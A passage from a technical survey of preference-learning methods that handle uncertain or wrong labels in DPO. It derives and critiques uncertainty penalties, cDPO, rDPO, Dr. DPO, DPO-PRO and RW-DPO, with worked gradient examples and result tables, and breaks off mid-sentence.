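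This uncertainty can't be calculated exactly for large neural networks, so researchers often estimate it with an ensemble. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* describes a method from Coste and colleagues that trains five reward models independently and subtracts a multiple of the variance of their scores. This greatly reduced over-optimisation, where the policy's estimated reward keeps rising while the quality of its answers falls.

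Disagreement within an ensemble measures how poorly the training data determine the reward, not how much people disagree. If raters split evenly between two answers and all five models predict that split, the measured uncertainty is low. The ensemble can also miss a wrong label if most of its models have fitted it.

### The additive penalty

Houliston, Pace and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization*, put the lower confidence bound into the RLHF objective. Write u(x, y) for the uncertainty of an answer's reward. The objective becomes

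expected value of [r(x, y) − u(x, y)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref).

Solving for the reward in terms of the ideal policy π*, as in DPO, gives

r(x, y) = β · log[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + u(x, y) + β · log Z(x).

The labels depend on r and not on the penalised reward, so r goes into the Bradley–Terry model. The Z terms cancel, and the loss for one pair is

−log σ(ρ + u_w − u_l),

where u_w and u_l are the uncertainties of the chosen and the rejected answer. This is the general form with a target margin of m = u_l − u_w. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* had derived the same margin in 2023.

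An uncertain chosen answer lowers the target and weakens the update, while an uncertain rejected answer does the opposite. With uncertainties of 1 for the chosen answer and 0.2 for the rejected one, the target is −0.8 and the initial gradient factor is 0.31 instead of 0.5. If the label were reversed, the target would be 0.8 and the factor 0.69. The penalty therefore favours the answer whose reward is better known, whichever one the annotator chose, and does not measure how likely the label is to be wrong.

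When the two uncertainties are equal, they cancel. A pair with an uncertainty of 3 for each answer gets the same update as a pair with none, although the method was meant to handle uncertain pairs carefully. Houliston and colleagues recognise this problem, which led them to their main method.

In reinforcement learning, pessimism mainly guards against actions that the data don't cover. DPO's loss, however, applies the uncertainty penalty only to answers in the dataset, so it never directly penalises an unfamiliar answer that the policy might write.

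### The multiplicative penalty

To stop the uncertainties from cancelling, Houliston and colleagues multiply the reward by an "energy factor", e^(−u/τ), where τ sets the strength of the penalty. Write a for e^(u_w/τ) and b for e^(u_l/τ), both at least 1, and r̂_w and r̂_l for the implicit rewards. The ideal policy is now π_ref(y|x) · exp(r · e^(−u/τ)/β) / Z(x). (The paper's appendix prints the additive version at this step, but its later formulas follow from the correct one.) Solving for r and taking the difference between the two answers gives

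a · r̂_w − b · r̂_l + (a − b) · β · log Z(x).

Unlike in DPO, the log Z(x) term remains unless the uncertainties are equal or Z is exactly 1. Houliston and colleagues assume that Z is close to 1, as they say it often is in practice, and drop the term. The loss is then

−log σ(a · r̂_w − b · r̂_l).

The dropped term can matter. Suppose half of the reference model's answers have a penalised reward of 1 and the rest have 0. With β = 0.6, the value used in the experiments, Z is 3.1 and β · log Z is 0.69. If a = 1.3 and b = 1, dropping the term changes the quantity inside σ by 0.21.

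The assumption also conflicts with the purpose of the penalty. Z is the reference model's average of exp(penalised reward/β). For that average to be 1, some rewards must be negative, unless they are all zero. The penalty multiplies an uncertain answer's reward by a number below 1, which lowers a positive reward, as intended, but raises a negative one. For example, a factor of 1/1.3 turns −2 into −1.54, so the uncertain answer looks better than it did before the penalty.

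### Does the penalty weaken updates?

Houliston and colleagues say their penalties weaken the gradient for uncertain pairs. We can check this for the multiplicative version using a pair whose answers are equally uncertain (a = b). The loss becomes −log σ(aρ), which is DPO with β multiplied by a, and the gradient factor is a · σ(−aρ), compared with σ(−ρ) for DPO.

The table uses a = 1.3, the value for an answer of average uncertainty at the setting that worked best. It also includes a third version, the "absolute" penalty, which sets m = −(u_w + u_l). Each answer has an uncertainty of 0.3.

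| Reward margin ρ | DPO | Additive | Multiplicative | Absolute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 1.21 | 0.80 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

The multiplicative penalty makes the update larger than DPO's when ρ is below about 1.1 and smaller when ρ is above it. Every pair starts at ρ = 0, so uncertain pairs initially get larger updates than under DPO. If the label is wrong and the model has learned to contradict it, as at ρ = −2, the update is 37% larger than DPO's. When only the chosen answer is uncertain, the first step raises its probability 1.3 times as strongly as DPO would.

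The pessimism affects only the margin at which training would settle. If 80% of raters prefer one answer, DPO's margin settles at 1.39 and the penalised margin at 1.07, which is closer to the reference model. With one label per pair and one pass through the data, many pairs may never reach these margins.

Only the absolute penalty always weakens the update for an uncertain pair, but like any lower target, it has little effect at ρ = −2.

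Houliston and colleagues also derive a penalty from the probability that the rejected answer is better, given the ensemble's average scores and their spread. If the rejected answer scores 0.3 higher and each score has a standard deviation of 0.3, this probability is 76%. This penalty comes closest to estimating whether the label is wrong, but their results table doesn't include it.

### The GPT-2 experiment

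Houliston and colleagues tested these penalties on a small scale, even for 2024. They used GPT-2 Medium, which has 355 million parameters, and the Anthropic-HH dataset. They trained five reward models built on GPT-2, each on a random 90% of the training pairs. On average, these models ranked about 67% of test pairs correctly. Any given training pair, mislabelled or not, had a 92% chance of being in the data of at least four of the five models, so their disagreement was a weak test of any single label.

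They fine-tuned the policy on the chosen answers, then ran DPO and its variants for one pass through the data. They tried each penalty at three strengths, and the middle one, 30%, worked best overall for every penalty. The table shows the mean reward of answers to 500 test prompts and to the 50 test prompts whose original answers had the most uncertain rewards.

| Model or answers | 500 prompts | 50 most uncertain |
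|---|---|---|
| Dataset's chosen answers | 0.306 | −0.350 |
| Dataset's rejected answers | −0.151 | −0.424 |
| Fine-tuned model | −0.026 | −0.253 |
| DPO | −0.001 | −0.271 |
| Additive, 30% | 0.021 | −0.292 |
| Absolute, 30% | 0.042 | −0.349 |
| Multiplicative, 30% | 0.099 | −0.083 |

On the 500 prompts, the multiplicative penalty's gain over DPO is about six standard errors. But the scores came from the same five-model ensemble whose uncertainty estimates guided the policy's training.

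The ensemble's scores were also unreliable. One prompt asked which herbs could cure cancer. The dataset's chosen answer warned against using herbs and scored 0.65, while a model trained with the additive penalty listed invented plants along with "Lampshade, Claudia" and scored 3.1. On the 50 uncertain prompts, the ensemble rated the small fine-tuned model's answers above the dataset's chosen ones. A higher score from this ensemble is therefore weak evidence of a better answer, especially where the ensemble is uncertain.

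The results also don't support the idea of weaker updates. The multiplicative penalty, which makes early updates larger, did best. The absolute penalty, which makes them smaller, did worse than DPO on the uncertain prompts at all three strengths, though slightly better on the full set. Plain DPO barely improved on the fine-tuned model, so it may have needed stronger updates. A natural control would be plain DPO with β = 0.78, which is 1.3 times the baseline's 0.6, but the baseline search included 0.6 and 1 and no value in between.

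It's unclear what the additive penalty did in these runs. The paper's appendix converts the ensemble's scores into probabilities that sum to 1 over the two answers in a pair. When one answer's probability rises, the other's falls by the same amount, so their uncertainties are always equal. The reported average uncertainties for chosen and rejected answers agree to nine decimal places. If training used these values, the additive penalty was zero for every pair and those runs were plain DPO. Yet their scores on the uncertain prompts ranged from −0.300 to −0.086 across the three penalty strengths, a wider gap than the multiplicative penalty's lead over DPO. The paper's sample answers show slightly different uncertainties within a pair, so training may have used the raw scores instead.

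### TUR-DPO: uncertainty from the reasoning

In *TUR-DPO*, Abas, Daneshfar and colleagues (2026) look for uncertainty in the reasoning behind an answer. "TUR" stands for topology- and uncertainty-aware, where topology means the structure of the argument. For each answer, the method extracts a small graph, usually of three to six claims, with arrows from each claim to those it supports. A topology score rewards graphs with a complete path from premises to conclusion and penalises circular reasoning, unsupported claims and contradictions.

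The uncertainty of an answer has two parts. The first is how much the score and the paths vary when the method extracts the graph three times with slightly different prompts or temperatures. For the second, a separate verifier model estimates the probability that each claim is correct, and the method averages the entropy of these probabilities. A claim with a probability of 50% contributes the most, and one with a probability near 0% or 100% contributes little.

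TUR-DPO averages the uncertainty of the two answers, ū, and turns it into a pair weight:

w = 1.2/(1 + ū), limited to the range from 0.05 to 1.

A pair keeps its full weight up to ū = 0.2, and the weight falls to 0.6 at ū = 1. On GSM8K, the median weight was 0.69. Unlike the multiplicative penalty, this weight reduces the whole update, whatever the model's current margin.

The loss also contains a "shaped reward", R, which combines the topology score with a semantic score for correctness and faithfulness, then subtracts a multiple of the uncertainty. For one pair, the loss is

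−w · log σ(ρ + γ · (R_w − R_l)).

The target margin is therefore −γ · (R_w − R_l). This has the opposite sign to ODPO's margin, which rises with the gap in quality. If the chosen answer has the higher shaped reward, the pair counts as partly learned and the policy gets a smaller update. With γ = 1 and a difference of 1, the initial gradient factor is 0.27. Reversing the label changes the difference to −1 and raises the factor to 0.73, so the wrong label gets the larger update.

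Abas and colleagues state that minimising the loss moves the policy towards answers with a high shaped reward. Under the printed formula, however, training fits the sum of the policy's margin and the shaped reward to the labels, so the policy learns only the part of the preference that the shaped reward doesn't already explain. Uncertainty about the chosen answer also raises the target through R, whereas in the additive penalty it lowers the target.

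### How much the weight contributes

The experiments covered six tasks and two families of open models, with 7 billion and 8 billion parameters. TUR-DPO did better than DPO on all six tasks, raising accuracy on GSM8K from 58.7% to 62.8% and on open-domain questions from 41.8% to 45.1%. With human graders, the gain on open-domain questions was only 0.7 points. PPO scored slightly higher than TUR-DPO in human evaluation on single-turn helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, at 67.9% to 67.2%.

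The paper's ablations roughly separate the effects of the weight and the shaped reward. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better.

| Version | GSM8K (%) | Open questions (%) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 58.7 | 41.8 | 0.101 |
| Weight only | 58.9 | 42.1 | 0.091 |
| Weight and shaped reward without topology | 59.6 | 42.8 | 0.093 |
| Shaped reward only | 60.3 | 43.4 | 0.105 |
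| Full TUR-DPO | 62.8 | 45.1 | 0.087 |

The weight alone added 0.2 points on GSM8K, far too little to distinguish from chance on a test of 1,319 problems. The shaped reward alone added 1.6 points, and the two together added 4.1. Abas and colleagues take this as a sign that the components reinforce each other. They may be right, but each score has a sampling error of about 1.3 points, and the ablation has no error bars.

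The weight had a clearer effect on calibration, where it accounts for most of the improvement. However, the confidence values came from the verifier and the judge model where available. The result shows that these values matched the accuracy of TUR-DPO's answers better, but it doesn't show that the policy's own confidence is lower when its answers are wrong.

The shaped reward also gives TUR-DPO information that DPO doesn't have. For mathematics, its semantic score can include whether the final answer is correct. A better graph extractor raised the GSM8K score to 64.1%, and a weaker one lowered it to 59.8%. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from this extra information about the answers, and less from uncertainty.

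### TUR-DPO with flipped labels

Abas and colleagues also flipped labels at random and measured performance on GSM8K. They call the scores win rates, but the scores without flipped labels are the same as the accuracies in their main results.

| Labels flipped | DPO | TUR-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.7 | 62.8 |
| 10% | 56.2 | 60.9 |
| 20% | 47.6 | 55.9 |
| 30% | 42.1 | 51.3 |

With 20% of labels flipped, TUR-DPO kept 89% of its original score and DPO kept 81%. DPO fell below the 52.3% that the fine-tuned model scored before preference training. TUR-DPO stayed above that score until the flip rate reached 30%.

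Abas and colleagues credit the uncertainty weight, but it can't distinguish randomly flipped labels from correct ones. The weight depends on the average uncertainty of the two answers, which stays the same when their labels are swapped. If 20% of labels are flipped at random, the flipped pairs still carry about 20% of the total weight. The weight shrinks most updates, which may slow the learning of wrong labels, but a lower learning rate could do the same.

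The shaped reward is a more plausible cause of the robustness, but not if the loss is implemented as printed, because the printed sign strengthens the updates on flipped pairs. If the code subtracts the term instead, a flipped pair gets a lower target, because the semantic score is still higher for the correct answer. The robustness would then come from an independent check of correctness. Running the weight-only version on flipped labels would test this.

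The weight may reduce the effect of real labelling errors more than that of random ones, because annotators and judge models probably make more mistakes on answers with fragile reasoning. Suppose half of the pairs are uncertain and 35% of their labels are wrong, compared with 5% for the rest. The overall error rate is then 20%, and halving the weight of the uncertain pairs cuts the wrong labels' share of the total weight to 15%. A method that estimates each label's reliability, as RW-DPO does, could in principle cut that share further.

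The paper also includes a theorem that bounds the bias from weighting by (1 − w_min) · ε, where ε is the flip rate and w_min is the smallest allowed weight. This bound is zero when every weight is 1, as in plain DPO, however many labels are wrong, so it doesn't measure the harm that wrong labels do.

### Pessimism without a separate reward model

Later methods take their uncertainty from DPO-trained policies. PEPO, from Barla and colleagues, splits the preference data into separate subsets and trains a small set of added weights on each. To answer a prompt, it applies a prompt-specific correction to the resulting policies' probabilities, takes the lowest value for each answer, and renormalises, so an answer is favoured only if every policy gives it a relatively high probability.

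Because the subsets don't overlap, a wrong label affects only one policy. This protects well against labels that favor a bad answer, because the other policies can keep that answer's combined probability low. It protects less well against labels that reject a good answer, because one policy alone can lower the combined probability.

Barla and colleagues prove that, for a finite set of prompts and answers, PEPO can compete with any policy that the data cover well, even if the data cover other policies badly. They report consistent gains over DPO on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and good results on one with 34 billion. Generating text is harder, though, because exact sampling draws an answer from one policy and accepts it with a probability that depends on the others. If the lowest probabilities that any policy gives each answer add up to only 0.01, it may need about 300 draws for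 a 95% chance of success. An approximation that needs less computation combines the policies one token at a time.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LatentCP-DPO*, use conformal prediction, which turns a model's predictions into sets that contain the true outcome at a chosen rate. They train a first DPO policy on some of the labelled pairs and use others to decide how improbable a label must be before they rule it out. They then train the final policy on unlabelled pairs. If only one ordering of the two answers remains plausible, the policy learns that ordering up to a limited margin. In their test on noisy labels, this limit corresponded to a preference probability of 80%.

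If both orderings remain plausible, or neither does, the loss pulls the margin back to zero. Its gradient factor is at least 0.5 whenever the margin isn't zero, so an uncertain pair gets a strong update towards indifference. TUR-DPO instead gives an uncertain pair a weaker update in the direction of its label.

Liu, Xu and colleagues prove that this caution can leave a bias that more unlabelled data won't remove. On language models, the benefit was small when they added no label noise. With Qwen3-8B, the method ranked 66.6% of test pairs correctly, compared with 66.5% for DPO. An adapted version of *Conformal Feedback Alignment* (2026), which multiplies each pair's loss by a reliability weight from conformal prediction, also reached 66.5%.

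LatentCP-DPO helped more when training on noisy labels lasted longer. In a test with a 0.5-billion-parameter model and 20% of labels flipped, DPO's accuracy on clean test pairs fell from 57.1% after four passes through the data to 54.1% after eight, while LatentCP-DPO's stayed near 57.4%. The two were almost level after four passes, so stopping DPO early would have achieved nearly the same result.

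## cDPO, rDPO and DPO-PRO: allowing for a rate of wrong labels

TUR-DPO and LatentCP-DPO assess every pair separately, which takes extra models or extra rounds of training. cDPO (conservative DPO) and rDPO (robust DPO) need only an estimate of the flip rate ε and don't identify which labels are wrong. cDPO uses the estimate to limit how far training separates any pair, whereas rDPO uses it to push every pair further apart to make up for the flipped ones. DPO-PRO, a 2025 method, gives each pair a range of plausible preference probabilities and trains on the one that gives the highest loss.

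### Two losses for one flip rate

Write ℓ(ρ) for DPO's loss on a pair, −log σ(ρ). With the label reversed, the loss would be ℓ(−ρ). Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's authors, proposed cDPO in 2023 as a mixture of the two:

(1 − ε) · ℓ(ρ) + ε · ℓ(−ρ).

This is label smoothing, a common technique for training classifiers, which replaces a label of 1 with 1 − ε. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, object that the average of this loss over random flips differs from DPO's loss on clean labels. Their method, rDPO, subtracts the second term and rescales the result:

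[(1 − ε) · ℓ(ρ) − ε · ℓ(−ρ)] / (1 − 2ε).

A label is correct with probability 1 − ε, which gives this loss, and flipped with probability ε, which gives the same expression with ρ and −ρ exchanged. In the average over both cases, the ℓ(−ρ) terms cancel and the coefficient of ℓ(ρ) is [(1 − ε)² − ε²]/(1 − 2ε) = 1, so the average equals the clean loss.

Since ℓ(−ρ) = ℓ(ρ) + ρ, both methods amount to DPO plus a linear term:

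cDPO: ℓ(ρ) + ε · ρ

rDPO: ℓ(ρ) − [ε/(1 − 2ε)] · ρ

cDPO penalises a wide margin and rDPO rewards one. The gradient factor is σ(−ρ) − ε for cDPO and σ(−ρ) + ε/(1 − 2ε) for rDPO. For one pair with ε = 0.2, this gives:

| Reward margin ρ | DPO | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 1.21 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| 1.39 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.05 | −0.15 | 0.38 |
| 6 | 0.002 | −0.20 | 0.34 |

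cDPO stops at ρ = log 4, about 1.39, where the model gives the recorded label a probability of 80%. If the margin goes beyond that, cDPO pulls it back. rDPO never stops, because its factor can't fall below 0.33.

### Averaging out errors or memorising them

Which method works better depends on whether the model can fit individual labels. If the model has to give the better answer the same margin in many similar pairs, and 20% of their labels are flipped, DPO settles at a margin of 1.39. cDPO settles at 0.75, so it adds to the shrinkage the flips already cause. rDPO keeps widening the margin, as DPO would with clean labels.

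A large model trained for several passes can instead learn each label separately, and then the flips no longer average out. On a flipped pair, cDPO limits the damage by stopping once the worse answer leads by 1.39. DPO keeps widening the gap, but its gradient shrinks as the gap grows. The factor that scales rDPO's gradient never falls below 0.33, and its loss has no lower limit, so the model can always reduce the loss by driving a mislabelled pair further apart. rDPO corrects the bias from wrong labels but makes memorising them more harmful, so it depends more on stopping training in time.

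The constant push also makes rDPO concentrate less than DPO on misranked pairs. At ε = 0.4 the constant is 2, twice the largest factor DPO can produce, so rDPO treats all pairs almost alike. This makes it much like the unweighted version of DPO whose output could degenerate.

Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that rDPO makes larger updates in the wrong direction on flipped pairs, and reply that correct labels outnumber flipped ones. That is true on average, but the larger updates make training noisier. Flips cause 1/(1 − 2ε) times as much random variation in the update as they do under DPO. The same factor appears in the bound that Chowdhury and colleagues prove on the policy's error, so rDPO needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as much data as DPO would with clean labels, or 2.8 times as much at a flip rate of 20% and 25 times at 40%. The full guarantee covers only log-linear policies, which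 correspond to training a network's last layer. For a whole neural network, the bound contains a term that more data doesn't remove.

The flips can also be built into the Bradley–Terry model, which gives the loss −log[(1 − ε) · σ(ρ) + ε · σ(−ρ)]. Chowdhury and colleagues reject this loss, as they do cDPO's, because its average over the flips doesn't equal the loss on clean labels. But if ε is right and data are plentiful, its minimum is still in the right place. It also gives less weight to labels that the model strongly contradicts. With ε = 0.2, its gradient factor at ρ = −2 is only 0.23.

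### Tests of rDPO

Chowdhury and colleagues first trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews. They labelled pairs of reviews with a sentiment classifier, kept only pairs with a clear gap in sentiment, and flipped 40% of the labels at random. After 1,000 training steps on these noisy labels, rDPO's reviews had an average sentiment score of 0.99, the same as DPO trained on clean labels. DPO trained on the noisy labels scored 0.88, and cDPO scored 0.83.

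This test suits rDPO well. The label errors were random and equally likely on every pair, as rDPO's derivation assumes. Training ran for 1,000 steps of 16 pairs each, which is only 1.6 passes through the 10,000 training pairs, so the model had little chance to memorise labels. The score measures only sentiment, so it wouldn't show whether the stronger push made the writing worse.

On Anthropic-HH, where the true flip rate is unknown, Chowdhury and colleagues tried four values of ε from 0.1 to 0.4, and 0.1 gave the best accuracy on held-out pairs. They also compared each model's answers with the dataset's chosen ones and measured the improvement in win rate over the fine-tuned starting model. With Llama-2-7B, the improvement was 51% for rDPO, 46% for DPO and 39% for cDPO. With GPT-2 Large, it was 24%, 22% and 18% respectively. The results have no error bars.

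cDPO did worse than plain DPO in all of these tests. However, label smoothing did help SimPO in Sun and colleagues' test with flipped labels, so it can work with a different loss and dataset.

### Dr. DPO: a best case, not a worst case

Dr. DPO is named after distributionally robust optimisation (DRO). Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann's *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) describes DRO as the search for decisions that perform best under the worst distribution in an "ambiguity set", a family of distributions consistent with what is known. For DPO, this would mean finding the policy with the lowest loss on the least favourable reweighting of the training data. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) develops such methods, using ambiguity sets of distributions within a fixed distance of the original data.

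Training against the true worst-case distribution can protect a model whose future users differ from its annotators, but it defends poorly against wrong labels. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that this distribution concentrates on examples with a high DPO loss. These are the pairs that the model ranks against the label, and they include many pairs with flipped labels.

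Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, present Dr. DPO as protection against the worst case, but their formula does the opposite. It looks for the nearby distribution under which the recorded labels are most likely, which gives the loss

−β′ · log(average of σ(ρ)^(1/β′)),

where β′ controls how far the distribution can move from the data. Each pair's weight is σ(ρ)^(1/β′), divided by the average of this quantity over all pairs. A very large β′ gives every pair the same weight, as in DPO. At the default β′ = 1, the weight is proportional to the probability that the model gives the recorded label.

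Suppose the model gives the better answer a margin of 2 in every pair, and 20% of the labels are flipped. A correctly labelled pair gets a weight of 1.21 and a flipped one 0.16. Multiplying these weights by DPO's gradient factors of 0.12 and 0.88 gives 0.14 for both, so the flipped pair no longer counts for more than the correct one. Dr. DPO gives the same low weight to a correctly labelled pair that the model still ranks wrongly. At the start of training, every margin is zero and all weights are equal, so the method relies on the model learning from the correct majority before it memorises the errors.

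A theorem in the paper is meant to show that a low Dr. DPO loss guarantees a low loss on correctly ranked data. However, the proof gives an upper bound on the labels' log-likelihood, and therefore a lower bound on the loss, so it does not establish this guarantee.

Wu and colleagues compared the methods on Anthropic-HH with Pythia-2.8B. Accuracy is the percentage of test pairs that the model ranks correctly. The win rate is the percentage of the model's answers that GPT-4 judged better than the dataset's chosen ones.

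| Method | Accuracy: no flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped | Win rate: no flips | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.6 | 61.3 | 55.2 | 54.4 | 49.0 |
| cDPO | 63.5 | 61.5 | 55.3 | 51.5 | 45.7 |
| rDPO | 64.4 | 62.5 | 57.1 | 52.2 | 53.5 |
| Dr. DPO | 66.2 | 64.2 | 58.8 | 56.7 | 61.7 |

Dr. DPO was the most accurate at every flip rate. It beat DPO even without added flips, possibly because the dataset already contained errors, as Wu and colleagues suggest. But its accuracy fell by 7.4 points when 40% of the labels were flipped, almost as much as DPO's, which fell by 8.4. Its win rate rose by 5 points with the same flips, although the model became much worse at ranking answers. Robustness could explain a small drop in win rate but not a rise, so the win rates probably vary a good deal between runs.

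### DPO-PRO: the worst preference probability

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, argue that a dataset's prompts and answers are fairly reliable but its preferences are uncertain. DPO-PRO ("DPO with preference robustness") therefore keeps every pair at its original weight and considers a worst case only for its label. This is an actual worst case, unlike the one in Dr. DPO.

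The method starts from a soft label q, an estimate of the probability that the first answer beats the second. The true probability p may differ from q, but only within the limit

(p − q)² ≤ η · q(1 − q),

where η sets the width of the range (the paper calls it ρ). For a given p, the loss is p · ℓ(ρ) + (1 − p) · ℓ(−ρ), with ρ now the margin of the first answer over the second. This changes linearly with p, so the worst value is always at one end of the range. If the model favours the first answer, the worst p is q − s, and if it favours the second, the worst p is q + s. Here s = √(η · q(1 − q)), cut off where p would leave the range from 0 to 1.

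Substituting the worst p gives

q · ℓ(ρ) + (1 − q) · ℓ(−ρ) + s · |ρ|.

The first two terms are ordinary DPO with a soft label. The last term penalises the size of the margin, whichever answer the model favours, and the penalty is largest when q is near 50%. Kim and colleagues describe it as a penalty for being overconfident about ambiguous pairs. The penalty adds almost no computation.

The penalty stops the margin earlier than the soft label alone would. If q is close enough to 50%, it holds the margin at exactly zero. With η = 0.1, the margins settle as follows:

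| Soft label q | Soft-label DPO | DPO-PRO |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 0.72 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 2.00 |
| 100% | no limit | no limit |

At this setting, DPO-PRO learns nothing from pairs with q between about 35% and 65%. When q is exactly 0 or 1, the penalty disappears and the method becomes plain DPO. An ordinary dataset has one label per pair, so q is always 0 or 1 and DPO-PRO is no different from DPO unless the developer first smooths the labels with a chosen ε. That smoothing brings back a single rate of wrong labels for all pairs.

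Soft labels can come from several annotators' votes, a reward model, or a language model judge. A judge can compare the same pair several times, state a score, or supply the probabilities it assigns to each verdict. All of these measure how consistent or confident the source is, not whether it is right. If a biased judge picks the same wrong answer every time, DPO-PRO treats the label as certain.

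The penalty sometimes strengthens a doubtful label instead of weakening it. If q is 80% but the model favours the second answer with ρ = −2, the gradient factor towards the first answer is 0.81, compared with 0.68 for soft-label DPO. DPO-PRO's penalty pulls every margin towards zero, so if the model is right and the soft label is wrong, it speeds up the mistake until the model starts to favour the first answer, and only then limits it.

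### Results on UltraFeedback

Kim and colleagues trained Phi-3-mini on UltraFeedback with soft labels q from a reward model. To add noise at level α, they replaced each q with (1 − α)q + α(1 − q). GPT-4o-mini then compared each model's answers with the dataset's chosen ones. The table shows the win rates in percent.

| Method | α = 0 | α = 0.3 | α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 43.8 | 36.2 | 27.0 |
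| Dr. DPO | 44.9 | 38.8 | 25.5 |
| DPO-PRO, η = 0.008 | 43.2 | 35.2 | 28.8 |
| DPO-PRO, η = 0.03 | 41.7 | 33.3 | 29.0 |
| DPO-PRO, η = 0.1 | 40.3 | 33.5 | 28.0 |

DPO-PRO was behind both other methods at α = 0 and 0.3, and ahead at 0.6. The ranking was similar on the reward model's own scores, except that DPO-PRO also led at α = 0 with the two smaller values of η. Kim and colleagues' figures show DPO and Dr. DPO ahead at α = 0.3, although they write that DPO-PRO did better on the reward model's measures at every noise level. The same team's later paper, *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025), corrects this claim.

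The noise also shifts every soft label rather than flipping a minority of labels, using the same formula as cDPO's smoothing with α in place of ε. At α = 0.3, a soft label of 90% becomes 66%, and every label still favours the same response as before. At α = 0.6 it becomes 42%, and every label slightly favours the wrong response. All the soft labels then lie between 40% and 60%, so DPO-PRO with η = 0.1 should leave the model unchanged. That is the best outcome when every label favours the wrong response, and it would explain DPO-PRO's lead. Kim and colleagues don't report a score for the model before preference training, which would show whether DPO-PRO did anything more.

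The comparison with Dr. DPO may not be fair either. Kim and colleagues print Dr. DPO's loss with the opposite sign, which gives the most weight to the pairs that Dr. DPO down-weights. If their code used that formula, they tested a different method.

### Deciding which mothers to call

The public-health test uses data from ARMMAN, a nonprofit that sends health messages by phone to mothers in India. In the simulation, health workers can make 210 live calls a week to a group of 2,100 women. A planning algorithm decides whom to call, using a reward function that gives some women higher priority. The language model's task is to write that function, a single line of code, from an instruction such as "Prioritize young and low-income beneficiaries".

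Judging such a function is hard without running the planner and seeing who gets the calls, so the labels are unreliable. Kim and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini compare 50 pairs of functions for each of 190 instructions. It judged each pair ten times, and the share of verdicts favouring each function became the soft label.

With Llama 3 8B and no added noise, DPO had a win rate of 55.0%, Dr. DPO 40.0% and DPO-PRO 35.3%. At α = 0.3, the order reversed, with 45.0% for DPO, 54.8% for Dr. DPO and 63.9% for DPO-PRO. Robustness is not a plausible explanation for DPO-PRO's gain of almost 29 points with worse labels, or for Dr. DPO's rising win rate on Anthropic-HH.

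The later paper used Phi-3-mini and added a more objective measure, each plan's reward under human-written reward functions. It also included the Decision Language Model (DLM), which uses Gemini 2.0 to improve its reward function over repeated simulations.

| Method | Reward: α = 0 | α = 0.3 | Win rate (%): α = 0 | α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLM | 6,073 | – | 24.8 | – |
| DPO | 5,465 | 5,707 | 15.4 | 13.8 |
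| Dr. DPO | 5,480 | 5,675 | 15.9 | 12.1 |
| DPO-PRO, η = 0.1 | 5,678 | 5,808 | 17.7 | 14.4 |
| DPO-PRO, η = 0.3 | 5,797 | 5,905 | 15.7 | 17.8 |

DPO-PRO earned a higher reward than DPO at both noise levels, but its lead was smaller with noise (3.5% at η = 0.3) than without (6.1%). Noise also raised the reward for every method that used the training data. Kim and colleagues suggest that it acted as a regulariser on labels that were already unreliable. That fits the formula, because adding this noise to DPO's labels is the same as smoothing them. The rise in DPO's score is therefore in effect a result for cDPO with ε = 0.3. The results have no error bars. DLM did best, but it needs a large outside model and takes longer as the number of women grows, whereas a fine-tuned model writes its function once.

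### One rate for every pair

Developers seldom know the flip rate. Hugging Face's TRL, a widely used training library, offers both cDPO and rDPO, but users set the rate themselves, anywhere from 0 to 0.5. Chowdhury and colleagues chose theirs by accuracy on held-out pairs. Random errors in those pairs wouldn't change which setting looks best on average, but systematic errors could. The value they chose for Anthropic-HH, 0.1, is well below the dataset's estimated error rate of about 25%, but the best setting need not match the true rate because ε also changes the size of every update.

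Even a correct average error rate can be wrong for most pairs, because annotators probably make more mistakes on close comparisons. Suppose half the pairs are easy, with 5% of labels wrong, and half are hard, with 35% wrong, so the overall rate is 20%. If the model has to treat all the easy pairs alike and all the hard ones alike, rDPO with ε = 0.2 corrects too much on the easy pairs, adding a constant push of 0.25 that more data does not remove. On the hard pairs it corrects too little, and the margin settles at 1.10 when it should keep growing. With cDPO, the margin settles at 1.21 on the easy pairs and 0.36 on the hard ones, lower than the 2.94 and 0.62 reached with plain DPO.

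Overestimating the flip rate is riskier with rDPO than underestimating it. If the true rate is below the assumed rate ε and the better answer is clear, the loss has no lower limit even with unlimited data. DPO-PRO avoids a single rate when real soft labels are available, but then depends on their accuracy. RW-DPO instead estimates from the training data how likely each label is to be wrong. Its developers compared it with several of these methods under flipped labels in October 2026.

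## RW-DPO: estimating which labels are wrong

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) replaces the single flip rate with a separate reliability for every pair. The method, RW-DPO, estimates these reliabilities while it trains the policy and needs no extra model. It assigns higher reliability to labels that match the policy's preferences and lower reliability to labels that strongly conflict with them.

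### From trusted to reversed

Write v for a pair's reliability, a number between 0 and 1 (w in the paper). RW-DPO assumes that the label records the true preference with probability v and its opposite with probability 1 − v. Before any penalty, the loss for one pair is

−log[v · σ(ρ) + (1 − v) · σ(−ρ)].

With v = 1 − ε for every pair, this is the loss that Chowdhury and colleagues rejected in favour of rDPO. At v = 1 the loss is DPO's. At v = ½ the bracket equals ½ whatever the policy does, so the pair has no effect. Below ½ the pair pushes the policy towards the rejected answer, and at v = 0 the loss is DPO's with the label reversed. The gradient factor is

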